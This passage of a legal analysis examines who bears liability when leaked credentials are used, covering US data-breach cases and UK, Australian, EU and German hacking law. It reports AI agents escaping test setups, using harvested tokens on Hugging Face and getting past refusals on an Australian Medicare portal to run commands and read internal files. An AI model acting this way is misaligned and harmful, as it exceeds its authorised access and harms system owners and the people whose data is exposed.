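Three months later Uber admitted to the 2016 breach that Joseph Sullivan had covered up. This time the key was in a private GitHub repository, but engineers used their own GitHub accounts to access Uber's repositories, and Uber did not ban password reuse or require a second login check, such as a code from a phone. The intruders said they got in with passwords from other companies' breaches. According to the FTC, they downloaded 25.6 million names and email addresses and 22.1 million names and phone numbers in a month, in addition to the license numbers.

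Uber had kept the second breach from the FTC while the agency was investigating the first, so the FTC withdrew the settlement and wrote a stricter one. Uber's privacy program now had to cover how it managed access keys, and Uber had to tell the FTC whenever it reported unauthorized access to consumers' information to any other U.S. government body. The new settlement carried no fine, though the FTC warned that Uber could face penalties if it failed to report certain later incidents. In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay the states $148 million.

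### Drizly and its chief executive

Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace that Uber later bought, had an early warning in 2018. An employee posted the company's AWS credentials on a public GitHub account, and somebody used them to mine cryptocurrency on Drizly's servers, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Takes Rare Step in Bringing an Enforcement Action Against Drizly*. This resembles what happened to the design firm with the $40,000 bill. The FTC probably would not have acted over this incident alone.

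Two years later, an intruder got into a Drizly executive's GitHub account. The executive had used the same seven-character password on personal accounts, and the intruder had obtained it from an unrelated breach (Alston & Bird, 2022). The account gave access to Drizly's source code and to AWS and database credentials. The intruder then changed the company's cloud security settings and took the personal information of about 2.5 million people.

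The FTC called Drizly's security an unfair practice, a charge that doesn't depend on any promise to customers. It also named the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, because he had neither taken charge of security properly nor hired a senior executive to do it. In January 2023 the FTC voted 4–0 to finalize an order requiring Drizly to destroy personal data it didn't need and set up a security program. Rellas must also set one up at any future business that collects information from more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security.

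Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's case against either, but the Third Circuit's *Wyndham* decision supports the unfairness theory. The FTC's complaint would apply equally if an AI agent had picked up the key, because it was about how the companies had protected the key. A manager who lets agents work in folders full of unguarded keys after one agent has used the wrong key is in much the same position as Rellas after 2018. A researcher whose leaked token opens only his own unpublished models faces little risk from the FTC, since no consumer's data is at stake.

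### Lawsuits by the people in the database

People whose data is exposed can also sue, and some have sued a company that never held their data. PowerSchool sells student record systems to schools. In December 2024 criminals got into its system with the login of an employee of Movate, a contractor, and took data on around 50 million people, according to a 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. In March 2026 Judge Roger Benitez let students and teachers pursue Movate for negligence and for careless hiring and supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). He also let negligence claims against PowerSchool proceed, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, written by lawyers for the plaintiffs.

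Movate is about as close as the cases come to a pure credential owner, since its contribution, according to the plaintiffs, was a stolen login.

California's consumer privacy law makes such suits riskier for businesses. When poor security at a covered business exposes certain unencrypted records, such as driver's license numbers, each affected resident can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving loss. A large retailer that exposed 10,000 Californians' license numbers could owe about $1 million or more. The retailer's own negligence claim against the lab whose agent took the records would probably fail, because the retailer would have lost only money.

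### Capital One's customers against Amazon

After Paige Thompson copied Capital One's files, the bank's customers sued both the bank and Amazon, its cloud host. The customers had never dealt with Amazon in that role, and Thompson had obtained the credentials through the bank's misconfigured firewall. A federal judge in Virginia still refused in September 2020 to dismiss most of the case. According to Mealey's (2020), he allowed claims of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, in part or in full, against the bank and Amazon.

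Amazon and Capital One asked the judge to reconsider his ruling, arguing that Virginia negligence law had so far applied only to physical injury and not to economic loss (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling*, 2020). The plaintiffs later argued that Amazon had taken on a duty to keep its networks secure and should have known about the threats to Capital One's data (MLex, *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case*, 2021).

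No jury decided the case. Capital One agreed to settle the customers' claims for $190 million, and a bank regulator had already fined it $80 million. The ruling therefore establishes little more than that a cloud host can be a proper defendant when its customer leaves a system unsecured.

Courts in other states have reached different answers about duty. In October 2024 a federal court in California held that consumers had plausibly alleged that Accellion, whose file-transfer software had carried their data, owed them a duty of care (Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024)). But those plaintiffs blamed flaws in the software itself, which is a stronger complaint than saying it accepted a valid key. Under Georgia law, a court found that Amazon had no duty to safeguard a customer's personal information after someone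 else got into her account (summarized in Midpage's *Bankhead v. Amazon.com, Inc*). Her CFAA claim also failed, because Amazon was not the one who had accessed the account.

In November 2019, Amazon also offered customers a new version of the service Thompson had exploited. The new version blocks her method, but the old one kept working for customers who didn't switch. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove earlier negligence. After the next breach, though, plaintiffs can point to the improvement as a precaution that was already available to a careful company.

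### Snowflake and the missing second check

Snowflake stores and analyzes data for other companies. From about April to June 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with valid usernames and passwords, many of which malware had stolen from employees' computers, sometimes years earlier. The accounts had no second login check. At least 165 organizations lost data, including AT&T and Ticketmaster, and more than 500 million people were affected, according to the lawsuits. Prosecutors charged two men with computer fraud and other crimes, even though the passwords were valid.

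Snowflake said that only customers with stolen credentials and no multi-factor authentication were affected, and that there was "no evidence our platform was breached." ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, also places the failure entirely on the customers' side because the platform did what they had configured it to do. But CIO Dive reported that Snowflake neither required multi-factor authentication nor turned it on by default, and the US cybersecurity agency treats having it on by default as a basic principle of secure design.

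Judge Brian Morris in Montana is hearing the combined federal cases over the Snowflake data breach. The plaintiffs allege that Snowflake and its customers were jointly responsible for protecting the data (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*). In October 2025 Morris refused to dismiss the consumers' case. Negligence claims will continue against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and LendingTree (Grande, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, 2025), as will claims under California, Montana and Massachusetts consumer statutes (MLex, *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward*, 2025). The next day he also let a case by parents and students from Los Angeles proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025).

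A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true. Morris has therefore decided only that both the customer and the platform may be at fault, and has not divided the fault between them.

The settlement money announced so far has come from Snowflake's customers. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, and Morris approved both deals that same month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). In December he permanently dismissed those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at both sides' request. Some customers that kept litigating have lost rulings. In July 2026 he ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material about its investigation and security spending, and fined the company $5,000 for abuses in withholding that material, as Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield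 Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports. In November the Ninth Circuit held that LendingTree could not force consumers into arbitration, because the design of its websites had prevented them from agreeing to the terms (Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*).

The harder dispute over how much each party owes may come later and in private. BTW Media's *Snowflake's credential theft campaign and the limits of shared responsibility* points out that Snowflake's annual report blames customers' failure to use the available controls, and also mentions possible disputes over indemnities. BTW Media makes a good argument that a customer who controls a setting is responsible for turning it on, but that this doesn't settle whether the platform chose a sensible default for a service holding so much data.

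Snowflake made multi-factor authentication the default for new accounts from October 2024, but only for human users. Snowflake (2024) exempted accounts that software uses to connect to other software, which are the accounts an AI agent is most likely to have a key for. A program can't read a code off a phone, so the comparable precautions for tokens are a narrow scope, a short lifetime and a restriction on which internet addresses may use them. A plaintiff who wants to use the Snowflake rulings after an agent's login will have to argue that the platform should have made these precautions the default.

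### How many leaked keys still work

GitGuardian, a French company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, runs its detector over the changes that programmers publish on GitHub. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company counted 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. (Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2024, 23.8 million, which would make the increase about 20%.)

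GitGuardian says it also checked in January 2026 whether leaked secrets that had been valid when it first found them still worked.

| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

These percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian could check and that worked when it found them, so they don't describe all 28.6 million. The company also profits from alarm about leaks. Even so, most of the owners in its sample seem to have done nothing for years. GitGuardian says teams put off replacing a key because they fear breaking something that depends on it.

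The retest is legally awkward because it resembles what the July agent did when it checked 14 Hugging Face tokens. GitGuardian's best protection is probably the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research.

Keys are even more common inside companies, where agents do much of their work. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. It also studied 6,943 machines compromised by the Shai-Hulud 2 worm, most of them automated build servers, and found more than ten secrets on 44% of them. An agent with permission to read such a machine will routinely come across misplaced credentials. Agents also add to the problem. Code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate.

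### Scanning, revocation and the standard of care

GitHub's secret scanning system looks for leaked keys in public code. A service such as AWS tells GitHub what its keys look like. When GitHub finds a match, it sends the string to that service, which checks whether the key is live and decides what to do. Anthropic deactivates its customers' keys when GitHub reports them. AWS usually leaves the key working, but it warns the customer and blocks the actions thieves favor most, including starting new servers. Since 2024, GitHub has also, by default, stopped users from publishing code that contains a key it recognizes.

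If the design firm's employee had leaked the key on GitHub, AWS's block might have prevented the $40,000 bill, provided AWS applied it before the agent used the key. A leak in a pastebin might not have triggered the block.

A plaintiff will argue that any careful platform should now do the same. The owner often doesn't know about the leak, while a platform can recognize its own tokens by their prefix and check them against its own records. Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, failing to take a precaution with so small a burden is hard to justify. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, other platforms' failure to take it is no excuse.

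A platform has fair reasons for not finding and cancelling every leaked credential. Cancelling a key without warning may shut down a clinic's booking system at night, which is presumably why AWS only restricts a leaked key. Scanners also miss many secrets, and no platform can search the whole internet. GitGuardian says that 46% of the critical secrets it finds have no automatic check, mostly because passwords and private keys have no standard form. The login that agents took from the pastebin archive on July 9 may well have been of this kind.

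A court might reasonably require a platform to look for its own tokens on its own site and act on reports from others, but not to search for them elsewhere. A platform that already scans could face a stricter rule in one respect, because someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, though usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or people relied on the protection. The argument against Amazon in the Capital One case was of this general type. It would be unfortunate if lawyers concluded that not scanning was safer, but the reliance requirement should usually prevent that.

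### Hugging Face as victim and host

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The 14 user tokens that one agent collected on July 10 were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face had issued those tokens, so it was better placed than anyone else to recognize them.

Hugging Face's documentation describes a scanner that checks users' uploads for working secrets and emails the uploader when it finds one. In 2024, after an earlier intrusion into Spaces, the company told users it had improved its ability to find leaked tokens and invalidate them. A token owner's lawyer would quote that statement. There seems to be no public explanation of how 14 working tokens got through. Someone other than the owners may have compiled the dataset, in which case an email to the uploader wouldn't have reached the people who could cancel the tokens.

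Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from liability for publishing what its users post, so a claim by the owners that Hugging Face should have taken down the dataset would probably fail. A claim that it should have cancelled tokens it had issued has better prospects because it isn't about publishing. The liability cap in the terms would still limit any damages, and each owner has probably lost little more than an afternoon's time.

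Hugging Face's duties to its other customers look modest too. GitGuardian reported that the only customer content the agents read was challenge solutions in five datasets, but OpenAI later reported that they had also read a private file from a user's account. Neither seems as sensitive as the license numbers and medical records in the big class actions.

If Hugging Face ever sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face had itself been negligent, because a machine that processed strangers' datasets held credentials that gave access to internal systems. GitGuardian recommends separating such machines from production and giving them keys that expire when the task ends. Hugging Face could reply that the agents got in through flaws it had not known about and that it noticed the intrusion within days. Breaches that start with stolen credentials take up to 186 days to identify,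 according to IBM figures that GitGuardian cites.

### What carelessness costs the owner

Most states reduce what a victim recovers when the victim's own negligence contributed to the harm. Suppose again that a marketing company's agent uses a stranger's token to delete $50,000 worth of the stranger's data, but this time the stranger had published the token and the platform had ignored a report about it. A jury puts 25% of the fault on the token's owner, 15% on the platform, 42% on the marketing company and 18% on the lab, so the owner bears $12,500 of the loss. The table also covers an owner whom the jury finds 60% at fault, perhaps for ignoring several warnings.

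| Rule | Most the owner can recover at 25% fault | At 60% fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce in proportion (California, New York) | $37,500 | $20,000 |
| Reduce, but pay nothing above 50% (Texas) | $37,500 | $0 |
| Any fault defeats the claim (Virginia, Alabama) | $0 | $0 |

Courts that apply the last rule usually make an exception when the defendant was reckless. To recover damages in those states, a victim who published a token would need to show that the lab or operator was reckless, not just careless.

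The platform's 15% comes to $7,500, but its terms may protect it from paying the owner that much. In California the owner could collect the whole $37,500 from the marketing company or the lab. Whichever one paid probably couldn't recover the platform's share, because California law generally doesn't require a party to contribute to a debt it never owed the victim. A liability cap that the owner accepted can therefore cost the marketing company or the lab money, even though neither agreed to it.

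None of these reductions is likely to apply under the CFAA. The statute doesn't provide for them, and courts rarely reduce damages for intentional wrongs because the victim was careless. A person who deliberately uses a stranger's key is therefore unlikely to owe less because the key was easy to find.

Even a blameless owner has to take reasonable steps to limit the loss once he knows about it. If GitHub emails him on Monday that his key is public, and an agent uses it to delete his files on Friday, he will struggle to recover anything for the deleted files. The platform's logs will normally show when the agent first used the key, and the email shows when he could have cancelled it.

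## How UK, Australian and EU law treat the same login

An American lab's agent can use a leaked token to log in to a computer in Leeds or Canberra. American courts have not settled whether a working credential amounts to permission, or whether a company can intend a login that nobody at the company chose. Legislation in the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union is much clearer about permission. Proving intent is mostly as difficult there as in the United States, though Australian and German law each offer a partial way around the problem.

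### The Prestel password

Britain has a computer crime statute largely because two journalists used somebody else's working password. In 1984 one of them, Robert Schifreen, obtained an engineer's login for Prestel, a British Telecom service that let subscribers read pages of information and exchange messages over a phone line. The user number was a row of 2s and the password was 1234, and accounts differ on whether he guessed them or saw someone type them at a trade show. He and the other journalist, Stephen Gold, explored the system for months and got into several mailboxes, including Prince Philip's.

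No statute covered this, so prosecutors charged the men with forgery. The 1981 forgery law made it a crime to create a "false instrument", which could be a disc, a tape or another device that stored information. The prosecution argued that the men had created one in the small area of memory where Prestel's computer held the number and password while checking them. A jury convicted both, and the judge fined Schifreen £750 and Gold £600.

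The Court of Appeal cleared them, and in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed. The judges reasoned that memory holding a password only momentarily had not "recorded" or "stored" anything. The prosecution's theory also treated the same equipment as both the forged document and the thing the forgery had deceived. In the judges' view, the men had got into a data bank by a trick, which was not a crime, and whether to make it one was up to Parliament. In 1989 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended new offenses, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act the following year.

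### Intent, consent and knowledge in the 1990 Act

Section 1 is the basic offense, with a maximum sentence of two years. The prosecution has to prove three things:

1. The defendant caused a computer to perform a function, intending to get access to a program or data.
2. The access he intended was unauthorized.
3. He knew at the time that it was unauthorized.

The first element covers any computer, including the defendant's own laptop. The Ninth Circuit traced which machine contacted the platform in Amazon's case against Perplexity, but a British court would have less reason to do so. The defendant also doesn't have to gain access. Testing a stranger's token satisfies this element even if the result is an error message.

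Under section 17, access is unauthorized if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. The definition doesn't mention passwords or other technical barriers, so the question that the US Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*, whether only such barriers can make access unauthorized, hardly arises. Someone who uses a live key found in a pastebin has no consent from the account's owner or the platform, so the access is unauthorized even though the key works.

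UK courts have convicted people even for minor computer misuse. In *Ellis v DPP* (2001), a Newcastle University graduate used campus computers that students had left logged in, although a member of staff had told him he wasn't allowed to. He compared it to reading a discarded newspaper, but the High Court upheld his convictions. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated through a charity website and come to suspect it was fake. He had typed a few characters into the address bar to see whether he could reach folders outside the public ones. The attempt failed and did no damage, and the judge fined him £400 with obvious regret.

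Section 3 covers damage and carries up to ten years in prison. It applies to anyone who commits an unauthorized act and either intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. As with the American offense of reckless damage, recklessness is enough only for the harm, and the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorized.

### Staff with valid access

British law is also stricter than American law about people who have their own login. Joan Ojomo was a credit analyst for American Express in Florida. Her login could open any customer's account, but the company had authorized her to work only on those it assigned to her. She opened others and passed the details to accomplices, who made forged cards and withdrew about $1 million from cash machines. The United States asked Britain to extradite one of them, Adeniyi Allison, which required the conduct to be a crime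 in Britain too.

The lower court refused on the section 1 charges. It relied on a 1997 decision about two police officers who had obtained details of cars from the police computer for private reasons, and reasoned that someone entitled to view one kind of data commits no offense by viewing more of that kind. The House of Lords rejected this in 1999. Lord Hobhouse explained that consent has to cover the actual data, and that Ojomo had no consent to open those accounts, whatever her login allowed. He thought the police case might have been correctly decided for a narrower reason, because the officers had asked a computer operator to run the searches and the operator was authorized to respond to such requests.

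British prosecutors now regularly charge police officers who look people up for private reasons, so Nathan Van Buren would probably have been guilty in Britain. The *Allison* decision also makes the case of the agent that gets a login for drafting invoices and reads the payroll records too simpler. Authorisation in Britain depends on what the company agreed to, not on whose name is on the account, so an email limiting the agent to invoices would normally make reading the payroll records unauthorised. The prosecution would still need to prove that a person knew the agent was going beyond the email.

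### The gap for reckless release

The Act works poorly for AI agents because it requires a knowing person. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya considered the July intrusion in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The firm doubts that anyone at OpenAI intended unauthorized access, as section 1 requires, and sees a possible gap in the law for people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm.

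The wording of section 1 supports the firm. The access a defendant *intends* must itself be unauthorized, and OpenAI was entitled to let its agents attack its own test machines. A prosecutor might point out that the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, and argue that OpenAI's intent for its agents to break into the test machines carries over to other computers. The British text seems to rule out that argument, because the access OpenAI intended was authorized.

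The same rule about unspecified targets works against the freelancer who tells his agent to use any login it can find. He intends access that he knows nobody has allowed, and it doesn't matter whose password the agent picks. He has probably committed the offense even if the agent looks for a password and finds none.

Companies are harder to convict in Britain than in the United States, because British courts traditionally required a guilty mind in someone at the top, the company's "directing mind". In 2023 Parliament widened this to senior managers for economic crimes such as fraud, and a government bill introduced in 2025 proposed the same for all crimes. Even under the wider rule, a senior manager has to know about the access. The 1990 Act also gives victims no right to sue, so a hacked company has to sue on another basis, such as breach of confidence.

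Reform has so far focused on other problems. The Home Office asked for evidence on the Act in 2021 and consulted in 2023 on new powers for investigators, including seizing internet domains. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defense for security researchers, whom the Act treats much like intruders. Mishcon de Reya expects that problem to grow as companies go beyond their own systems to defend themselves. Such a defense would have helped Daniel Cuthbert, but it wouldn't criminalize releasing an agent recklessly.

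### Restricted data and corporate culture in Australia

Australia's main computer-misuse offenses are in the federal Criminal Code. Section 478.1 makes it an offense to intentionally cause access to restricted data, or modification of it, knowing that the access or modification is unauthorized. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. "Restricted data" means data in a computer that an access control system protects. Data in a storage account that opens only to a token easily meets this definition, even if the token is on a public web page, because the account still requires the token.

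Section 477.2 covers a person who modifies data without authorization and is at least reckless about impairing it, and carries up to ten years in prison. For all these offenses, an ulterior purpose doesn't by itself make access unauthorized. Australian law is therefore closer to *Van Buren* than to the British practice on police officers.

Under the Code, a person causes access if his conduct "substantially contributes" to it. A researcher who starts an agent and keeps it running surely contributes substantially to what it does, so nobody has to decide whether the agent is a tool or an actor in its own right.

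Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, wrote after the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that intention could be difficult to prove where a model acts of its own accord or outside its parameters, and that evidence would often be abroad. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A lab that knew its agents routinely logged in to strangers' accounts and kept running them the same way might meet that test. Knowing only that this might happen would not be enough, because awareness of a risk counts only as recklessness.

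The Code's rules on companies are more unusual. Under section 12.3, a court must attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorized or permitted the offense. A prosecutor can prove authorization or permission through the board or a senior manager, but also by showing that a corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offense, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture here means an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the whole company or in the part where the conduct took place.

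An Australian court could consider how the testing team had treated earlier escapes, as well as what its members knew, an approach that has no close equivalent in American courts. Suppose a team's agents had used outside tokens three times, and the team had noted each incident as a curiosity, but nobody had changed the setup before it happened a fourth time. An Australian prosecutor could call that a practice of tolerating unauthorized access.

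The defense could reasonably reply that the section attributes a state of mind to a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", and that no offense took place if no human being had the necessary intent. The prosecutor would answer that the researcher who ran the agent supplies the physical element and the company's culture supplies the mental one, and that Parliament wrote the rule so that a company couldn't escape liability because each individual was innocent. The prosecutor's reading seems closer to the section's purpose, but prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, and no court appears to have applied them to software.

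### The Medicare statistics portal

Australia had an early chance to test these rules in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent apparently did not use a credential, so the incident shows what these offenses cover when no password is involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public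 data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency on September 10, using an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. The agency's testers confirmed on September 15 that the vulnerability was real, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email.

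Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in New York. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports him saying that the agent had tried different techniques and gained unauthorized access to the portal, but that there was no evidence it had reached personal information or the agency's wider network. Albanese also said the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got around the blocks. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

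According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions it sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way to return.

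Others doubted that there had been a break-in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, checked old copies of the site in the Internet Archive. For more than a decade the portal had needed no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page and a guest address that signed in any visitor automatically. The site's published code sent people who wanted statistics to the guest address, and it also listed internal file names. The files the agent supposedly wrote to the server might have been chart images, which the portal created whenever someone requested a chart. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term".

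The archive evidence is good on the login, because an agent that follows a site's own directions to a guest address has not evaded a password. It explains the whole incident much less well. OpenAI reported that the agent made the server list its files and show parts of its settings, which a guest asking for a chart doesn't do, and the agency's testers confirmed a flaw. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that agents they linked to OpenAI used standard attack techniques on other sites in May and June while doing ordinary data retrieval, including slipping database commands into web requests. One target was the health institute that the Medicare agent had tried first.

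iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials. The settings that the agent read could have contained credentials, but nobody has published the agent's logs. No public account describes the agent logging in anywhere with a credential from the portal. If it did, that credential would be a harvested one, and the doubts about the guest address would not excuse its use.

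### Whether the portal intrusion was an offense

The guest address weakens a charge under section 478.1, which protects only restricted data, because statistics that any guest could open were not restricted. The charge fits the server's internal files better, because the portal let guests request reports but not browse its program files. The agent's small test file could count as modifying data. OpenAI could not claim that the agency had invited the testing, because Services Australia, in *Report a cyber security system risk*, asks people to report weaknesses but does not allow them to test its systems.

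A British prosecutor would have to show only that nobody had consented to that kind of access and that the defendant knew it, not that the files were restricted. In either country, the defendant's state of mind would be harder to prove. OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending, and The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports the company's position that the incident was unintentional and that it learned of it only in August. Anyone who first heard of the access in August could not have known in June that it was unauthorized. The prosecutor's strongest argument would rest on the corporate culture rule, and the important evidence would be how OpenAI's staff had responded to agents that probed websites in May.

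Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. He also ordered a rapid review. In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) issued its *Terms of Reference*, which included the question of whether existing offenses and penalties were sufficient. OpenAI apologized on September 29 and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

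The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10. It plans to create an AI regulator that can impose penalties, and to legislate in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. When a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

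One recommendation implies that the present offenses may not be enough. Australian officials are to consider a new offense for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the idea by saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Britain created a similar offense for bribery in 2010, but it still requires a person to have paid a bribe, whereas the Australian offense would not require any person to be guilty.

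The government withheld the full report at first, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. PM&C has since published its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The reviewers found that OpenAI cooperated constructively after the first contact, but that its original notification was late and badly delivered. They also found that the government's own procedures for cyber incidents, designed for malicious attackers, didn't work well for this one. Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

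An Australian whose private data an agent had taken could also sue for serious invasion of privacy, which has been possible since 2025. Recklessness is enough, but Sparke Helmore thinks a private individual could find it hard to get evidence of what went on inside the AI company.

### The EU's 2013 directive

Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, sets minimum rules for hacking offenses, and each member state writes those rules into its own criminal law. It requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" when the offender commits it "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the system's owner nor another rightholder has authorized it and national law does not permit it.

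In European law, the argument about *hiQ* and published tokens becomes the question of whether a person infringes a security measure by entering a correct password. The natural answer is yes, because a password check is a security measure and a person who passes it by pretending to be the customer has defeated it. The directive also requires countries to punish people who deliberately obtain or distribute passwords for use in an offense, so European lawmakers evidently thought that a working password could be the means of a crime.

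According to the EU directive's preamble, access that only breaches a user policy or terms of service should not lead to prosecution. If an agent reads payroll records with a login meant for invoices, that might therefore not be an offence in a country that stays close to the directive's minimum requirements, though it would be in Britain.

The preamble also excludes people who didn't know that their access was unauthorized. The directive goes further for companies than for individuals. A company must be liable when someone in a leading position commits the offense for its benefit, and also when poor supervision by such a person made it possible for somebody "under its authority" to do so. The drafters were thinking of employees. The supervision rule requires that a person under the company's authority committed the offense, and an AI agent isn't a person. The rule applies if a tester knowingly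 lets an agent use a stranger's token while his manager ignores it. If no human knew that the access was unauthorized, there was no offense, so the company isn't liable under this rule.

### Modern Solution

A German case appears to be the closest any court has come to considering the kind of found credential that agents use. In 2021 a freelance programmer was trying to fix a fault for a merchant who used software from a company called Modern Solution to connect to online marketplaces. He noticed that the software was linking to a database on the company's server, and he found the database password in readable form in the program file. The company had given every merchant the same password, so when he logged in he saw records of his client and of some 700,000 shoppers who had bought from other merchants.

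He reported the problem, and it became public the same month. Modern Solution filed a criminal complaint, and police searched his home and took his equipment. Section 202a of Germany's criminal code punishes anyone who overcomes special protection to get access to data not meant for him. The local court in Jülich at first refused to try him because it thought a password anyone could read out of the program was not special protection. The regional court in Aachen disagreed and sent the case back. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted him and fined him €3,000. He lost two appeals, the last in 2025 before the higher regional court in Cologne.

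The defense had argued that opening the file in an ordinary text editor was enough to reveal the password. The courts whose view prevailed held that the password still protected the data, even though the company had distributed that password with the program, and that the man knew when he logged in that the other merchants' data was not meant for him.

This is a harsh result for someone who had a good reason to look at the connection and told the company what was wrong. But it is hard to fault legally on the point that matters here, that the owner's carelessness with the password didn't make a closed database open. In November 2024 the German justice ministry proposed exempting security research from section 202a, but the governing coalition collapsed that week and the proposal went no further at the time.

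An agent working for the same merchant could easily have found the misplaced password and tried it. If the merchant had only asked for the fault to be fixed, it would have lacked the programmer's intent.

But German intent is wider than American intent. For most crimes, a person acts with intent if they see the result as a real possibility and accept it, which lawyers call conditional intent. Someone who sees the same possibility but seriously trusts that it won't happen is only negligent, and section 202a does not punish negligence. The distinction could matter a good deal for an operator who has watched his agent try other people's passwords and accepts it. It could also matter for a lab if internal messages showed that staff expected some escapes and accepted them. OpenAI would point to its isolated test environment as proof that it trusted nothing would get out, and on the facts now public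 that argument would probably succeed.

Companies can't commit crimes under German law, but authorities can fine them for offenses by their managers. Authorities can also fine a company when an owner or manager negligently fails to supervise the business and a violation follows that proper supervision would have prevented. This supervision rule is a more promising basis for action against a careless operator than section 202a, although it too applies only if somebody in the business broke the law.

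### The new Product Liability Directive

European criminal law therefore provides little recourse against a company that was only careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but only for some victims. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and replaces 1985 rules that left it unclear whether software was a product.

Software, whether installed or used over the internet, now clearly counts as a product under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and so do AI systems. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a business. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the directive among the many EU laws that providers of agents must deal with. It also stresses that the company that supplies a model and the company that builds an agent on it may be different and have different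 obligations. Under the directive, a victim can claim from the maker of the finished product and from the maker of a defective component, which could well include a lab's model.

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking account of its ability to learn after it goes on sale. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can't exclude liability to the victim by contract.

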